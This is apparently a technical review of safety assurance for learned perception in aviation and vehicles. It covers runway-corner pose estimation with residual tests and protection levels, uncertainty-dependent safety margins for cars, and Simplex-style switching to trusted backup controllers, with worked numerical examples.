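The camera that Beyer Bruvik and colleagues simulate has an $F$ of about 7,350 pixels. From 2 kilometres away, the near end of a 50-metre-wide runway is 184 pixels wide. If the whole runway appears one pixel too far left, the aircraft's calculated sideways position is off by 27 centimetres, but if the runway appears one pixel too wide, the distance calculated from its width is off by 11 metres. Distance is much harder to measure than sideways position, and its error grows with the square of the range.

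Each corner gives two measurements, one horizontal and one vertical. The six unknowns in the pose are three position coordinates and the pitch, roll and heading angles. A solver searches for the pose whose predicted corners best match those the network found, giving less weight to uncertain corners.

### An uncertainty for each corner

Valentin and colleagues' network takes a 224-by-224-pixel crop around the runway. For each runway corner, it computes a coarse grid of scores, which a softmax turns into weights. The corner's predicted location is the weighted average of the grid positions, so it can lie between two cells. Another layer, trained with the kind of penalty described in the previous section, predicts a horizontal and a vertical standard deviation for each corner.

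The training set had 10,093 images from LARD, a public collection of runway images, and the validation set had 1,261. The average error was 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, depending on which of three standard image networks was the starting point. With a conventional output layer, the same networks had errors of 1.5 to 10.6 pixels. These errors are in pixels of the cropped image. Images were shrunk before cropping when the runway was too large for the crop, so half a pixel could correspond to several pixels of the original.

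The predicted uncertainties were well calibrated but slightly too small. Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing each standard deviation by about 20% for safety-critical use. Even a correction this small matters for rare errors, because if the true standard deviation is 1.2 times the predicted one, a bound that should fail 5 times in a million fails about 140 times in a million.

### Rejecting impossible runways

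A network can still be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar image, so Valentin and colleagues add RAIM's residual test, applied to the gaps between the detected corners and those that the best-fitting pose predicts. Four corners give eight measurements for six unknowns, which leaves two to spare, as in the earlier example with three instruments and one unknown. For a false-alarm probability of 1 in 100,000, the threshold is again 23.0. (The pseudocode in the paper has the final comparison the wrong way round and would reject the most ordinary values, but the text describes the test correctly.)

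On the validation images, the test values closely followed the expected chi-square distribution. Valentin and colleagues then simulated a fault that they describe as a common failure mode, in which the network places the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The resulting test values were clearly separate from the normal ones. A runway of the correct length cannot look like this from any position, so even the best-fitting pose leaves large residuals.

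This shows only that the test can work for one kind of fault of one size. A smaller displacement would be harder to detect and might still be dangerous, so the system also needs a protection level.

### Which faults the bound covers

Beyer Bruvik and colleagues consider faults that include misidentified corners and runway edges. They set up a fault hypothesis for each set of corners that could be wrong, such as corner 3 alone or corners 3 and 4 together. Without some restriction, the protection level would be infinite, because certain combinations of errors look exactly like a view from somewhere else.

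The restriction comes from counting. A fault can be covered only if the remaining healthy points are enough to determine the pose. With $n$ points, $m$ unknowns and $s$ faulty points, this requires

$$2(n-s) \geq m, \quad\text{or}\quad s \leq n - \frac{m}{2}.$$

| Points | Unknowns | Measurements | Faulty points the bound can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 (orientation known) | 8 | 2 |
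| 5 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| 8 | 6 | 16 | 5 |

When only the four corners are available and the orientation is unknown, the bound covers only one faulty corner. The misplaced far end in the earlier test moves two corners, so the bound doesn't cover that fault, even though the residual test detected it. Detecting that fault doesn't limit the error that other two-corner faults could cause.

Four corners are also too few to identify which one is faulty. Leaving out any corner leaves six measurements for six unknowns, and in general some pose fits these perfectly, so the system can only discard the whole image. Additional points, such as markings at the runway threshold, would help with both problems.

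### Computing the bound

The calculation starts from a permitted integrity risk (1 in 100,000 in the case study). The algorithm first subtracts the probability of all fault combinations that it doesn't cover. It then assigns half of the remaining risk to ordinary noise and half to undetected faults. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues split it equally because they had no fault statistics on which to base a better division.

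The next step is to find the most dangerous direction for a fault. A satellite fault makes one distance too long or too short, but a corner can move in any direction in the image. In the notation of the satellite section, with $f$ for the fault and $H^\dagger = (H^TH)^{-1}H^T$, the slope for pose coordinate $j$ is

$$g_j = \frac{\left|(H^\dagger f)_j\right|}{\left\|(I - HH^\dagger)f\right\|}.$$

The slope is the pose error divided by the part that the test can detect. For each corner, a closed formula gives the direction with the highest slope, so the method can be used without knowing how the network will fail.

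The algorithm then finds the largest undetected fault it needs to allow for. It assumes that each corner is faulty in 1 image in 10,000, so one of the four is faulty in about 1 in 2,500. To stay within its half of the risk, the test may miss about one fault in 80. The fault size at which it misses exactly that share, $\bar\lambda$, is about 7.0 standard deviations, compared with 4.8 for the threshold. A larger fault would do more damage, but the test would miss fewer than one in 80 of them.

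Finally, the algorithm adds a margin for noise. The protection level is

$$\text{PL}_j = g_{\max,j}\,\bar\lambda + k\,\sigma_j,$$

where $g_{\max,j}$ is the highest slope of any covered fault, $\sigma_j$ the standard deviation of the pose coordinate, and $k$ about 4.6 with these inputs. If the highest slope for height were 1.5 metres and the standard deviation 1.2 metres, the bound would be $7.0 \times 1.5 + 4.6 \times 1.2 = 16$ metres, two thirds of it due to a fault that may not exist.

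### The runway case study

Beyer Bruvik and colleagues applied this to a simulated runway 50 metres wide and 3 kilometres long. The simulation used only the geometry, without images or a neural network, and gave each corner coordinate a noise of one pixel. For an aircraft 2 kilometres away on a three-degree glide path, the protection levels were:

| Direction | Orientation unknown | Orientation known |
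|---|---|---|
| Along the runway | over 700 m | under 140 m |
| Sideways and in height | 24 to 52 m | about 2.5 m sideways and 6 m in height |

When orientation was unknown, the bound on pitch was below half a degree, but those on roll and heading were above four degrees. The position bounds are so large partly because moving forward and pitching the camera change a head-on view of the runway in nearly the same way.

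For a rough comparison, satellite approaches down to 200 feet have alert limits of 40 metres horizontally and 35 metres vertically. With known orientation, only the bound along the runway exceeds these limits. An error in this direction also affects height, because the correct height on a glide path depends on the distance to the runway. An aircraft that is 700 metres closer than estimated should be 37 metres lower, and one that is 140 metres closer should be 7 metres lower. The permitted risk in the case study is also 50 times the 2 in 10 million that EGNOS allows for an entire approach, and a lower permitted risk would make all the bounds larger.

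An inertial reference system, which measures rotation and acceleration, can supply the orientation, but the calculation treats that orientation as exact. With this camera, a heading error of 0.05 degrees shifts every corner by more than six pixels, six times the assumed noise.

Adding points along the runway edges also tightens the bound. From 1 kilometre away, with unknown orientation, the bound along the runway fell from over 400 metres with four points to about 32 metres with 20 and below 26 metres with 30. Most of the gain comes from the first few extra points, because four corners leave little redundancy. With many points, the noise part of the bound shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$ and the fault part to $n^{-3/4}$.

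But each extra point adds another possible fault. At the assumed rate, the probability that two or more of 30 points are faulty is 4.3 in a million. If the algorithm covers only single faults, that uses up 43% of the permitted risk. Using 46 points would use up all of the permitted risk, so the algorithm would have to cover double faults too.

### Normal noise

The bound assumes that ordinary corner errors are normally distributed and that the network estimates their size correctly. The best evidence for this comes from Airbus, where Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026, *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*) trained and tested a similar system on more than a million real images from approaches by day, at dusk, at dawn and at night. The normal distribution fitted the runway-corner errors well, but it fitted much less well when they applied the method to joints in photographs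 of people, where large errors were more common. They think runways are easier because their shape and appearance vary less.

Their coverage measure compares stated and actual rates at levels from 1% to 99%, but the noise term in the case study requires the distribution to hold at 99.9995%. In *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2024) tested a simulated case in which three quarters of the errors had a standard deviation of one pixel and the rest three pixels. A normal distribution with the same overall variance puts about 1 error in 200,000 beyond 7.9 pixels, whereas this mixture puts 1 in 480 there. The linear method for calculating pose uncertainty, which Beyer Bruvik and colleagues also use, gave unreliable results in this test.

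Engineers could deal with heavier tails with an overbound, as they do for satellites. The 20% increase that Valentin and colleagues suggest is a first step toward one, but they chose it to fit the validation images as a whole and did not specifically check the tails.

### Near-linear geometry

The formulas assume that the image changes linearly with pose near the estimated pose. This works for small errors but is inaccurate for an error of 700 metres at a range of 2 kilometres. The linear formula predicts that the near end of the runway would look 64 pixels wider from 700 metres closer and 64 pixels narrower from 700 metres further away, but the actual changes are 99 and 48 pixels. The bound is therefore least reliable when it is largest, although a system with such a large bound would be unavailable anyway.

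Klushyn and colleagues found that their uncertainties were well calibrated in the image but less so after conversion to a position. They blame the linear approximation at long range and small errors in the camera's own calibration, which the conversion ignores.

Other methods avoid the linear approximation by solving the problem for many simulated errors. In Valentin and colleagues' 2024 comparison, the linear method took 0.4 milliseconds and the alternatives took 53 to 311 milliseconds. A camera that delivers 30 images a second leaves only 33 milliseconds for each. The premise of linearity is still easier to repair than the others, because a camera's geometry is known exactly and engineers can check the approximation by simulation.

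### The missing fault rate

Satellite navigation faults have been recorded for many years, but Beyer Bruvik and colleagues say no comparable fault model exists for neural networks that locate points in images. They assume a fault rate of 1 in 10,000 for each corner and leave measuring it to future work.

The effect of a wrong assumption depends on how wrong it is. For four corners and unknown orientation, their formulas give:

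| Fault rate per corner | Share of the permitted risk used by multiple faults | Faults the test may miss | Size of fault that can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | under 0.01% | 1 in 8 | 5.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 1 in 80 | 7.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 60% | 1 in 2,000 | 8.0 |
| 2 in 1,000 | 240% | none | no finite bound |

As the fault rate rises a hundredfold, the size of fault that can escape detection changes by only about a third. Above about 1.3 faults per 1,000 images for each corner, the bound fails because double faults alone exceed the permitted risk. The 2025 study's 1,261 validation images are too few to show that a network stays below that rate. Even if the network had made no gross error on any of them, the 95% upper confidence limit on the fault rate would be 2.4 per 1,000.

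To measure the rate of gross errors, engineers could record images and the aircraft's precise position during ordinary landings. Klushyn and colleagues did this with differential GPS, which corrects satellite errors using a nearby ground station. A computer can use the true position and orientation to calculate where each corner should appear, then count the gross errors.

Showing with 95% confidence that a corner fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 independent cases without a failure. Successive images from one approach are not independent, because they show the same runway in the same weather. If each approach contributed 500 images, a million images would cover only 2,000 approaches.

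The data would also have to show how often several corners fail together. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues assume that corners fail independently, and under that assumption a simultaneous failure of all four is practically impossible. But if one corner fault in ten had a cause that affected all four, all four would fail together in 1 image in 100,000, which would account for the entire permitted risk.

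Ruling out joint failures at that rate would take about 300,000 approaches without one. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each land four times a day could collect this data in 75 days. Rare conditions are harder to cover. If one landing in 1,000 is in fog, the data would include only 300 foggy landings, enough to show at best that failures in fog are rarer than 1 in 100. After retraining the network, engineers would also have to show that the earlier data still applies.

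### Errors that affect every corner

Ordinary errors are not always independent either. Valentin and colleagues sometimes found correlated errors between different corners in real sensor data. When they simulated a correlation of 0.7 and included it in the pose calculation, the stated uncertainty remained accurate. When they left it out, the calculation understated the uncertainty. Correlated errors also weaken the residual test. In their 2025 paper, Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't detect a fault if the errors are perfectly correlated.

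Fog may affect all the corners at once. When Klushyn and colleagues tested their system on a foggy approach to Charlotte, it failed in several images, and its uncertainty estimates, learned from errors in normal conditions, did not consistently reflect this. A navigation system that used these estimates without adjustment would give the failing camera too much weight. A residual test might catch some of these failures, since corners that the network places almost at random rarely form a possible runway. Klushyn and colleagues don't report such a test for the fog images.

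The system can also drop corners whose estimated uncertainty is too high. This improves accuracy, but with four corners and unknown orientation, dropping even one leaves no spare measurements. The residuals are then practically zero however large the errors are, so the test can't detect them.

The residual test is less able to detect a wrong runway than errors caused by fog. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) describes a landing system that keeps the runway candidate with the highest confidence and matches its corners to known coordinates. Suppose an airport has two identical parallel runways 300 metres apart. If the network locates all four corners of the left runway perfectly but the system matches them to the coordinates of the right one, the calculated position is 300 metres off. The residuals are zero, and the sideways protection level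 could still be 2.5 metres. Mathematically, this is the same as a spoofing attack that shifts all satellite signals consistently, but it can happen without an attacker. Using extra points on the same runway wouldn't reveal the error.

If the other runway is shorter but equally wide, the mismatch resembles the misplaced far end, and the test has a good chance of detecting it. Valentin and colleagues did not face this problem in their 2025 experiments because they first cropped each image around the correct runway. Images in Airbus's collection show up to three runways.

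To catch such an error, the system needs a measurement that doesn't depend on identifying the runway. A radio altimeter would not help, since it measures height above the ground and both runways are at the same height. An inertial system that had an accurate position a minute earlier would show that the aircraft cannot have moved 300 metres sideways since then. But comparing the camera and inertial positions may not reveal the mistake if the camera selects the wrong runway from its first image and GPS has been unavailable for long enough that the inertial position is hundreds of metres off.

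## Margins that widen with uncertainty

The landing systems described so far withdraw their guidance when an error bound exceeds a fixed limit. A system can also respond gradually, by staying further from its limits as its uncertainty grows. Industrial plants have long used a simple, related method in which engineers calculate the margin once, before startup.

### Trip setpoints

A trip setpoint is the instrument reading at which a protection system shuts a plant down. Suppose the pressure in a vessel must not exceed 160 bar. If the system tripped at a reading of exactly 160 bar, a sensor that reads 2 bar too low would let the pressure rise to 162. Engineers in nuclear and process plants therefore place the setpoint below the limit by the total uncertainty of the instrument:

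$$\text{setpoint} = \text{limit} - \left(\sqrt{e_1^2 + e_2^2 + \dots + e_n^2} + B\right).$$

The $e_i$ are the sizes of independent random errors, and $B$ is a bias, an error that always acts in the same direction. Suppose the sensor itself contributes 1.5 bar, its drift between calibrations 1.0 bar and the electronics 0.5 bar. The square root of the sum of their squares is 1.87 bar. A bias of 0.6 bar brings the total to 2.47 bar, so the setpoint is about 157.5 bar.

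The formula assumes that the random errors are independent, so it gives less than their plain sum of 3.0 bar. If heat in the room shifts all three together, engineers have to add them directly, and the setpoint drops to 156.4 bar. In nuclear plants the errors are usually 95% figures, so the setpoint doesn't cover every possible error. It also doesn't cover the pressure rise while the shutdown takes effect, so engineers leave a separate margin for that.

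A wider allowance for uncertainty lowers the setpoint, which causes more needless shutdowns. If the plant normally runs at 155 bar, a setpoint of 157.5 bar leaves 2.5 bar for ordinary fluctuations and for readings that are too high.

A fixed margin suits a pressure sensor, because its errors change slowly and engineers can measure them in advance. But a camera's distance estimate might be several times less accurate in fog than in sunshine. A fixed margin wide enough for fog would make a car drive very slowly even on a clear day, so computing the margin from the current uncertainty makes more sense.

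### Margins recomputed while running

A chance constraint limits the probability of crossing a boundary. Let $x$ be the true state of the vehicle and $a^Tx \leq b$ the condition for staying on the safe side. The requirement is

$$P(a^Tx \leq b) \geq 1 - \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the accepted risk. If the estimate $\hat{x}$ has normally distributed errors with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, this is equivalent to

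$$a^T\hat{x} + z\sqrt{a^T\Sigma a} \;\leq\; b.$$

The square root is the standard deviation in the direction of the boundary, and a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than $z$ standard deviations with probability $\epsilon$. For a risk of 1 in 1,000, $z$ is 3.09. A car passing a wall would keep at least 0.62 metres away if the standard deviation is 0.2 metres, and at least 1.55 metres away if it is 0.5 metres.

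This calculation is the same as the one for the protection level, and it also assumes that the stated distribution is right in the tails. The risk $\epsilon$ applies only to a single moment. A controller that checks the constraint ten times a second makes 600 checks a minute, and with independent errors a risk of 1 in 1,000 per check adds up to 45% per minute. Real errors persist from one check to the next, which lowers the figure, but the risk over a whole trip can still be far above $\epsilon$. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* therefore requires the vehicle to stay safe throughout the trip with probability $1-\epsilon$. This requirement is much stricter, and the review calls the exact problem intractable.

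Robust predictive control replaces the probability with a hard bound. A predictive controller calculates the best sequence of commands for the next few seconds, carries out only the first one and then repeats the calculation. In the robust version, engineers assume that each step adds an error of at most $\bar{w}$, and they tighten the constraint to leave room for the accumulated error. For a single coordinate, if feedback leaves a fraction $a$ of the error after each step, the predicted position $k$ steps ahead must satisfy

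$$\hat{x}_k \;\leq\; b - \bar{w}\,(1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{k-1}).$$

With $\bar{w}$ = 10 centimetres and $a$ = 0.5, the margin is 10 centimetres after one step and 15 after two, and it never exceeds 20. If nothing corrected the errors ($a$ = 1), it would reach a metre after ten steps. The vehicle is guaranteed to stay within the boundary, whatever the distribution of the errors, as long as none of them exceeds $\bar{w}$.

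A control barrier function is a quantity $h(x)$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe region. The controller limits how quickly $h$ may shrink:

$$\dot{h}(x,u) \;\geq\; -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $u$ is the command, $\dot{h}$ the rate of change of $h$, and $\alpha$ a positive constant. If $h$ is the distance to a wall and $\alpha$ is 0.5 per second, the vehicle may approach at 5 m/s from 10 metres away and at 1 m/s from 2 metres. A safety filter checks the planner's command against this condition and, if necessary, replaces it with the closest command that satisfies it. If the measured distance $\hat{d}$ could be wrong by $\delta$, the permitted approach speed becomes

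$$v \;\leq\; \alpha(\hat{d} - \delta).$$

An error bound of 2 metres thus lowers the speed at 10 metres from 5 to 4 m/s.

The method needs a model of how the vehicle moves, and there must always be a command that satisfies the condition. In the simple example, there might not be one. At 30 m/s the rule would allow the vehicle to be 60 metres from the wall, but following the rule from there would require braking at 15 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver. Engineers have to build the braking limit into $h$, for instance by subtracting the braking distance.

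The bound $\delta$ can also change during the drive. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) increases the assumed perception error when the sensor data look unlike the training data, which makes the safety filter more cautious. The method maintained safety in simulations of a small racing car with a laser scanner and a four-legged robot with a camera. It needs no labels for the new data and no description of how conditions have changed, neither of which a vehicle has on the road. But as with other scores for unfamiliar inputs, the margin can differ widely from the network's actual error.

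### Speed and stopping distance

For a car, the most useful margin is often a lower speed. Let $D$ be the measured length of clear road ahead, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that measurement, $\tau$ the delay before the brakes act and $b$ now the braking deceleration. The car can stop in time if

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} \;\leq\; D - 3\sigma.$$

The left side is the distance covered during the delay plus the braking distance. Solving for the highest permitted speed gives

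$$v = -b\tau + \sqrt{b^2\tau^2 + 2b\,(D - 3\sigma)}.$$

With 40 metres of clear road, a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the result depends on the range uncertainty as follows:

| Standard deviation of the range | Distance the car may count on | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 40 m | 17.7 m/s (64 km/h) |
| 1 m | 37 m | 16.9 m/s (61 km/h) |
| 5 m | 25 m | 13.5 m/s (49 km/h) |
| 10 m | 10 m | 7.8 m/s (28 km/h) |
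| 13.3 m | 0 m | 0 |

The first few metres of uncertainty reduce the safe speed only slightly. Each further metre reduces it more, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so losing a metre makes a bigger difference when the speed is already low.

Hidden areas shorten $D$ itself. If a parked van blocks the view, *Contingency Planning* treats as unsafe some states that would be safe with a clear view, because somebody could be behind the van. If the van is 20 metres away and the range uncertainty is 1 metre, the car in the example is limited to 10.8 m/s, even if nobody is there.

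The formula assumes that the uncertainty doesn't jump. Suppose a car is travelling at 16.9 m/s when it enters a fog bank and the standard deviation rises from 1 metre to 5. The car needs 37 metres to stop, but the rule now lets it assume that only 25 are available. Even if the new standard deviation is correct, it comes too late to restore the margin, because the car would have had to slow down before it reached the fog.

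### What the uncertainty should act on

Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, slowed a student racing car according to the entropy of a neural network's output. The car drives between coloured cones, and the network classifies the track ahead as straight or as an easy, medium or hard bend to either side. They chose a network that can assign belief to groups of classes, such as "medium or hard left". It classified 75.5% of 184 test images correctly, compared with 67.9% for a conventional network. The controller scales the speed that the planner requests:

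| Entropy | Share of the requested speed |
|---|---|
| under 2.2 | 100% |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% |
| 2.6 or more | throttle cut |

These thresholds are high. With seven classes the entropy cannot exceed 2.81 bits, and 2.2 bits corresponds to four or five equally likely classes. The car therefore keeps its full speed even when the network's output is that uncertain. On test images where the network misclassified a hard right as an easy left, the average entropy was 2.31 bits, which would reduce the speed by only 20%.

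Manchingal and colleagues show speed traces from two drives. On a regular course, the car followed the planner's requested speed for about 35 seconds, then slowed briefly, and later nearly stopped in some tighter sections. On a course with fallen and randomly placed cones, its speed often dropped to nearly zero. They give no crash counts, lap times or comparison drives without the scaling. The test shows that a network's uncertainty can control a real car's speed, but not whether this made the car safer.

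Entropy alone also doesn't indicate what the car might hit. Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues (2026) found in *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* that a direct penalty on uncertainty was hard to tune, because large uncertainty is unavoidable at high speed and harmless in an open field. Their full-size off-road vehicle uses a learned model to predict its own motion over the next five seconds, including the spread of possible positions, headings and speeds. For each candidate path, the planner scores the expected motion and eight displaced versions of it, and takes the worst score at each point in time. Uncertainty therefore counts against a path only if the vehicle would hit a tree, roll over or break some other constraint in one of the displaced versions.

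In a muddy field, the vehicle slid sideways at up to 5 m/s and kept the throttle high, because there was room. It slowed to pass between a tree and a ditch more than a metre deep. An earlier version of the system, which used speed rules based on the distance and density of hazards, had rolled over into that ditch.

A single number sets how far the displaced versions lie from the expected motion. Gibson and colleagues drove the same trails with displacements of two standard deviations and of one:

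| | Two standard deviations | One standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| First section (1.92 km) | 204 s | 179 s |
| Second section (about 1 km) | 99 s | 93 s |

Halving the margin cut travel time by 12% on the first section and 6% on the second. One run per setting is too few to measure the change in accident risk. The margin limited speed less than the planner's handling of unseen ground did. The planner treats ground its sensors haven't seen as impassable, and plans far enough ahead to be able to stop before it.

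The predicted spread at first grew too large for fast driving or narrow gaps, because the model ignored the steering corrections the vehicle would make. Gibson and colleagues reduced the spread with hand-tuned feedback, which they call a heuristic. This is equivalent to choosing an $a$ below 1 in the tightening formula. The model also estimates mainly random scatter, so the margin might not widen at all on a surface unlike anything in its training data.

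### Choosing the width

Standard robust control needs a compact description of the possible errors and a way to calculate how they spread. Trisovic, Carron and Zeilinger (2025), in *Predictive Control for Driving under Uncertain Road Geometry Estimated from Onboard Vision*, point out that neither is available for a road shape reconstructed from camera images. A common alternative, scenario control, checks a sample of possible cases, but its probability guarantees assume the samples come from the true error distribution, which is also unknown here.

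They therefore use sampling without the guarantee. The controller estimates the centreline of the road, samples other plausible centrelines within a distance $D_c$ of the estimate, and looks for one sequence of commands that would keep the car on the road whichever of these centrelines is correct. They tested it with simulated miniature cars on a road 50 centimetres wide. The worst error in earlier centreline estimates had been 8.8 centimetres, so they set $D_c$ to 10 centimetres.

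On one track, the largest distance between the car's centre and the true centreline in ten runs was 22.6 centimetres when the controller used only the estimate, and 17.6 when it used ten centrelines. The limit was 25, so the car's centre stayed on the road either way, but the smallest margin grew from 2.4 to 7.4 centimetres.

On a second track, with five centrelines, Trisovic and colleagues varied $D_c$:

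| $D_c$ | Largest deviation in all runs | Average of each run's largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 22.6 cm | 17.9 cm |
| 10 cm | 19.0 cm | 17.0 cm |
| 15 cm | 21.6 cm | 17.2 cm |
| 20 cm | 22.4 cm | 15.5 cm |

A margin that is too wide does almost as badly on the first measure as one that is too narrow. Trisovic and colleagues suggest that centrelines far from the estimate lead the controller to worse solutions on difficult parts of the track. But the first measure depends on a single moment in ten runs, and the widest setting was the best on the second measure, so the data only weakly support the choice of 10 centimetres. That setting slowed the car only slightly, to an average of 1.47 m/s from 1.49 m/s without any margin.

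The margin's width stays fixed during the drive, so this is closer to a trip setpoint than it first appears. Trisovic and colleagues propose adjusting the width to the quality of the current images but haven't done so. The adjustment might matter outside the simulation because, on images from a real track with 50 centimetres on each side of the centreline, the worst estimate was off by 29 centimetres, more than half of the available room.

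### When the estimate is too small

When a network is confident but wrong, the margin is too small to protect the vehicle. In the braking example, suppose the true standard deviation is 5 metres but the system reports 1. The car drives at 16.9 m/s and keeps 3 metres in reserve. Based on the reported uncertainty, it would fail to stop in time in about 1 case in 740, but the true rate is more than 1 in 4. If the obstacle is 10 metres closer than measured, the car hits it at 30 km/h. At the speed appropriate for the true uncertainty, it would have stopped with 5 metres to spare.

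*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) tested what happens when the true state falls outside the margin. In the simulations, a car followed another vehicle and stayed in its lane, with two neural networks to find the vehicle ahead and the lane markings. Three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers gave 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all 54 with perfect perception, but with the networks it was safe only in the nine with clear skies. In the other 45 it left the lane or hit the vehicle ahead.

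The correction uses another network, trained on about 5,000 pairs of true and perceived states, to list the true states that could have produced the current observation. The controller then acts as if the most dangerous of these were the true one. For example, if the vehicle ahead appears to be 30 metres away but could be anywhere between 22 and 35, the controller treats it as 22 metres away.

This kept the car safe in 33 of the 45 failing scenarios (73%) and increased the average driving time by only 2.8%. Miao and colleagues prove that the correction always works provided that the list contains the true state and that any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. They found that the list had missed the true state in the 12 scenarios that still failed. In separate test data, the list contained the true state for 91.2% of observations, so it missed about one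 in eleven.

The correction's success also depended on the controller, with one steering method succeeding in all 15 failing scenarios and another in only six. The second condition of the proof may be harder to meet than it looks. Braking for a vehicle 22 metres away is still safe if the vehicle is actually 30 metres away. But if the car could be near either edge of the lane, steering sharply away from the left edge might push it over the right one.

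Valentin and colleagues suggest multiplying every reported standard deviation for runway corners by a constant, which helps if the network is overconfident by a similar factor everywhere. Scaling this way does little if the network misses an obstacle entirely. $D$ is then wrong, and the car may estimate 40 metres of clear road where there are 15. A minimum margin that doesn't depend on the network limits the damage, but it also makes the car drive more slowly when the network is right.

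### When the estimate is too large

Overestimating uncertainty can also cause accidents, even though it makes the vehicle more cautious. Suppose a false alarm raises the range uncertainty in the braking example from 1 to 10 metres. The car brakes from 16.9 to 7.8 m/s even though the road ahead is empty. A driver 25 metres behind who reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard ends up 11 metres behind. If the driver reacts after three seconds, the cars collide.

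The small delays in the tests by Trisovic and Miao and their colleagues don't measure this risk. The miniature cars drove alone, and in the cruise-control scenarios the only other vehicle was in front. The racing car sometimes nearly stopped on a regular course, which would be dangerous in traffic.

Wide margins can also leave a vehicle with no permitted movement. Gibson and colleagues' vehicle stopped and reversed at a creek because reflections from the water appeared as a deep ditch in its map. In a narrow street, a chance constraint may require more room on each side than the street has. The optimisation then has no solution, so the designer must decide in advance whether the vehicle should accept a higher risk or stop.

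Slowing down for a second look doesn't help if the cause of the uncertainty is on the car itself. If a lens is dirty, slowing to a walking pace doesn't improve the image, and the rule will keep the car at that speed until somebody cleans the lens.

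## Switching to a trusted backup controller

A wider margin still leaves the normal controller in control. If that controller is a neural network, or otherwise too complex to verify, engineers can add a simpler, trusted controller that takes over before the normal one causes an accident. This is the Simplex architecture, the best-known form of run-time assurance. It consists of the normal, or primary, controller, which need not be fully trusted, a backup controller, a monitor and a switch.

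Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the monitor and the backup are usually easier to verify than a controller that also has to perform well, because they only have to keep the vehicle safe. Engineers can also retrain or replace the primary controller without repeating that verification. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

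### The last moment to switch

The monitor has to check whether the backup controller could still prevent an accident, which is a stricter test than whether the vehicle has avoided one so far. A car driving toward a wall at 100 mph from two feet away has not hit anything yet, but no backup controller can prevent the crash.

Let $C$ be the set of allowed states, such as all those in which an aircraft is above the ground. Let $\phi_b(t;x)$ be the state that the vehicle reaches after $t$ seconds if it starts in state $x$ and the backup is in control. The state $x$ is recoverable if

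$$\phi_b(t;x) \in C \ \text{ for all } t \in [0,T] \quad\text{and}\quad \phi_b(T;x) \in B.$$

$B$ is a set of states in which the backup can keep the vehicle safe indefinitely. For a car, $B$ could contain the states in which the car is stopped in a safe place, and for an aeroplane, those in which it circles at a safe height. Without the second condition, the monitor would accept a manoeuvre that is safe for ten seconds but leaves the aeroplane too close to a mountain to avoid it.

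Let $R$ be the set of all recoverable states, and $F(x_t, n)$ the next state if the vehicle carries out command $n$. In the decision rule from the first section, the admissible commands are then

$$A = \{\,n : F(x_t, n) \in R\,\}.$$

If the vehicle starts in $R$, it never leaves $R$, whatever the primary controller proposes, because every accepted command and the backup both lead to another state in $R$.

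Engineers can calculate $R$ before the vehicle operates, or the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre during operation. Calculating $R$ in advance needs little computing power on board but becomes impractical for complicated vehicles. Simulation works better when the surroundings change, but its predictions become less accurate further into the future.

Now take an aircraft that is descending at 50 m/s. The backup needs 0.5 seconds to take effect and then accelerates the aircraft upwards at 40 m/s², roughly what a 5g pull achieves against gravity. Before it levels off, the aircraft loses

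$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 50 \times 0.5 + \frac{50^2}{2 \times 40} \approx 56 \text{ metres},$$

so the switch has to happen at least 56 metres above the ground.

A common shortcut is to simulate the primary controller and switch to the backup if the simulation predicts an accident within a fixed time. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, show that this doesn't guarantee safety, because inertia and delays can make the switch too late. In one example, an aircraft is descending at 50 m/s and a monitor that looks one second ahead triggers at 50 metres. The aircraft is still descending at 22 m/s when it hits the ground. At 25 m/s the same monitor triggers at 25 metres and the aircraft needs only 20 metres to recover, so tests at low speed wouldn't reveal the problem.

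Switching at the edge of $R$ is safe, but Miller and colleagues note that it can prevent harmless uses of the primary controller. For example, the primary controller might be about to turn into a valley, while a backup that can only pull up straight ahead would no longer clear the ridge.

### Allowing for an uncertain state

The monitor doesn't know the true state. It has to consider a set $\hat{X}$ of all the states that the vehicle could be in, given the measurements and their possible errors. It must also allow for disturbances such as wind. The condition then applies to every state that the vehicle could reach under the backup:

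$$\text{Reach}_b(t;\hat{X}) \subseteq C \ \text{ for all } t \in [0,T] \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Reach}_b(T;\hat{X}) \subseteq B.$$

A larger $\hat{X}$ means more states to check, and a single unrecoverable one is enough to trigger the switch. In the example, each additional source of uncertainty raises the switching height:

| What could be wrong | Worst-case height loss | Switching height |
|---|---|---|
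| Nothing | 56 m | 56 m |
| Terrain up to 20 m higher than mapped | 56 m | 76 m |
| Also, descent up to 5 m/s faster than measured | 65 m | 85 m |
| Also, backup up to 0.2 s slower | 76 m | 96 m |

Calculating the exact set of reachable states is usually too slow, so engineers use a simpler shape that is certain to contain it. Hobbs and colleagues describe a method that encloses the reachable states in a box, using one simulation of a system with twice as many variables. The box also contains states the vehicle could never reach, so the switch may come earlier than necessary.

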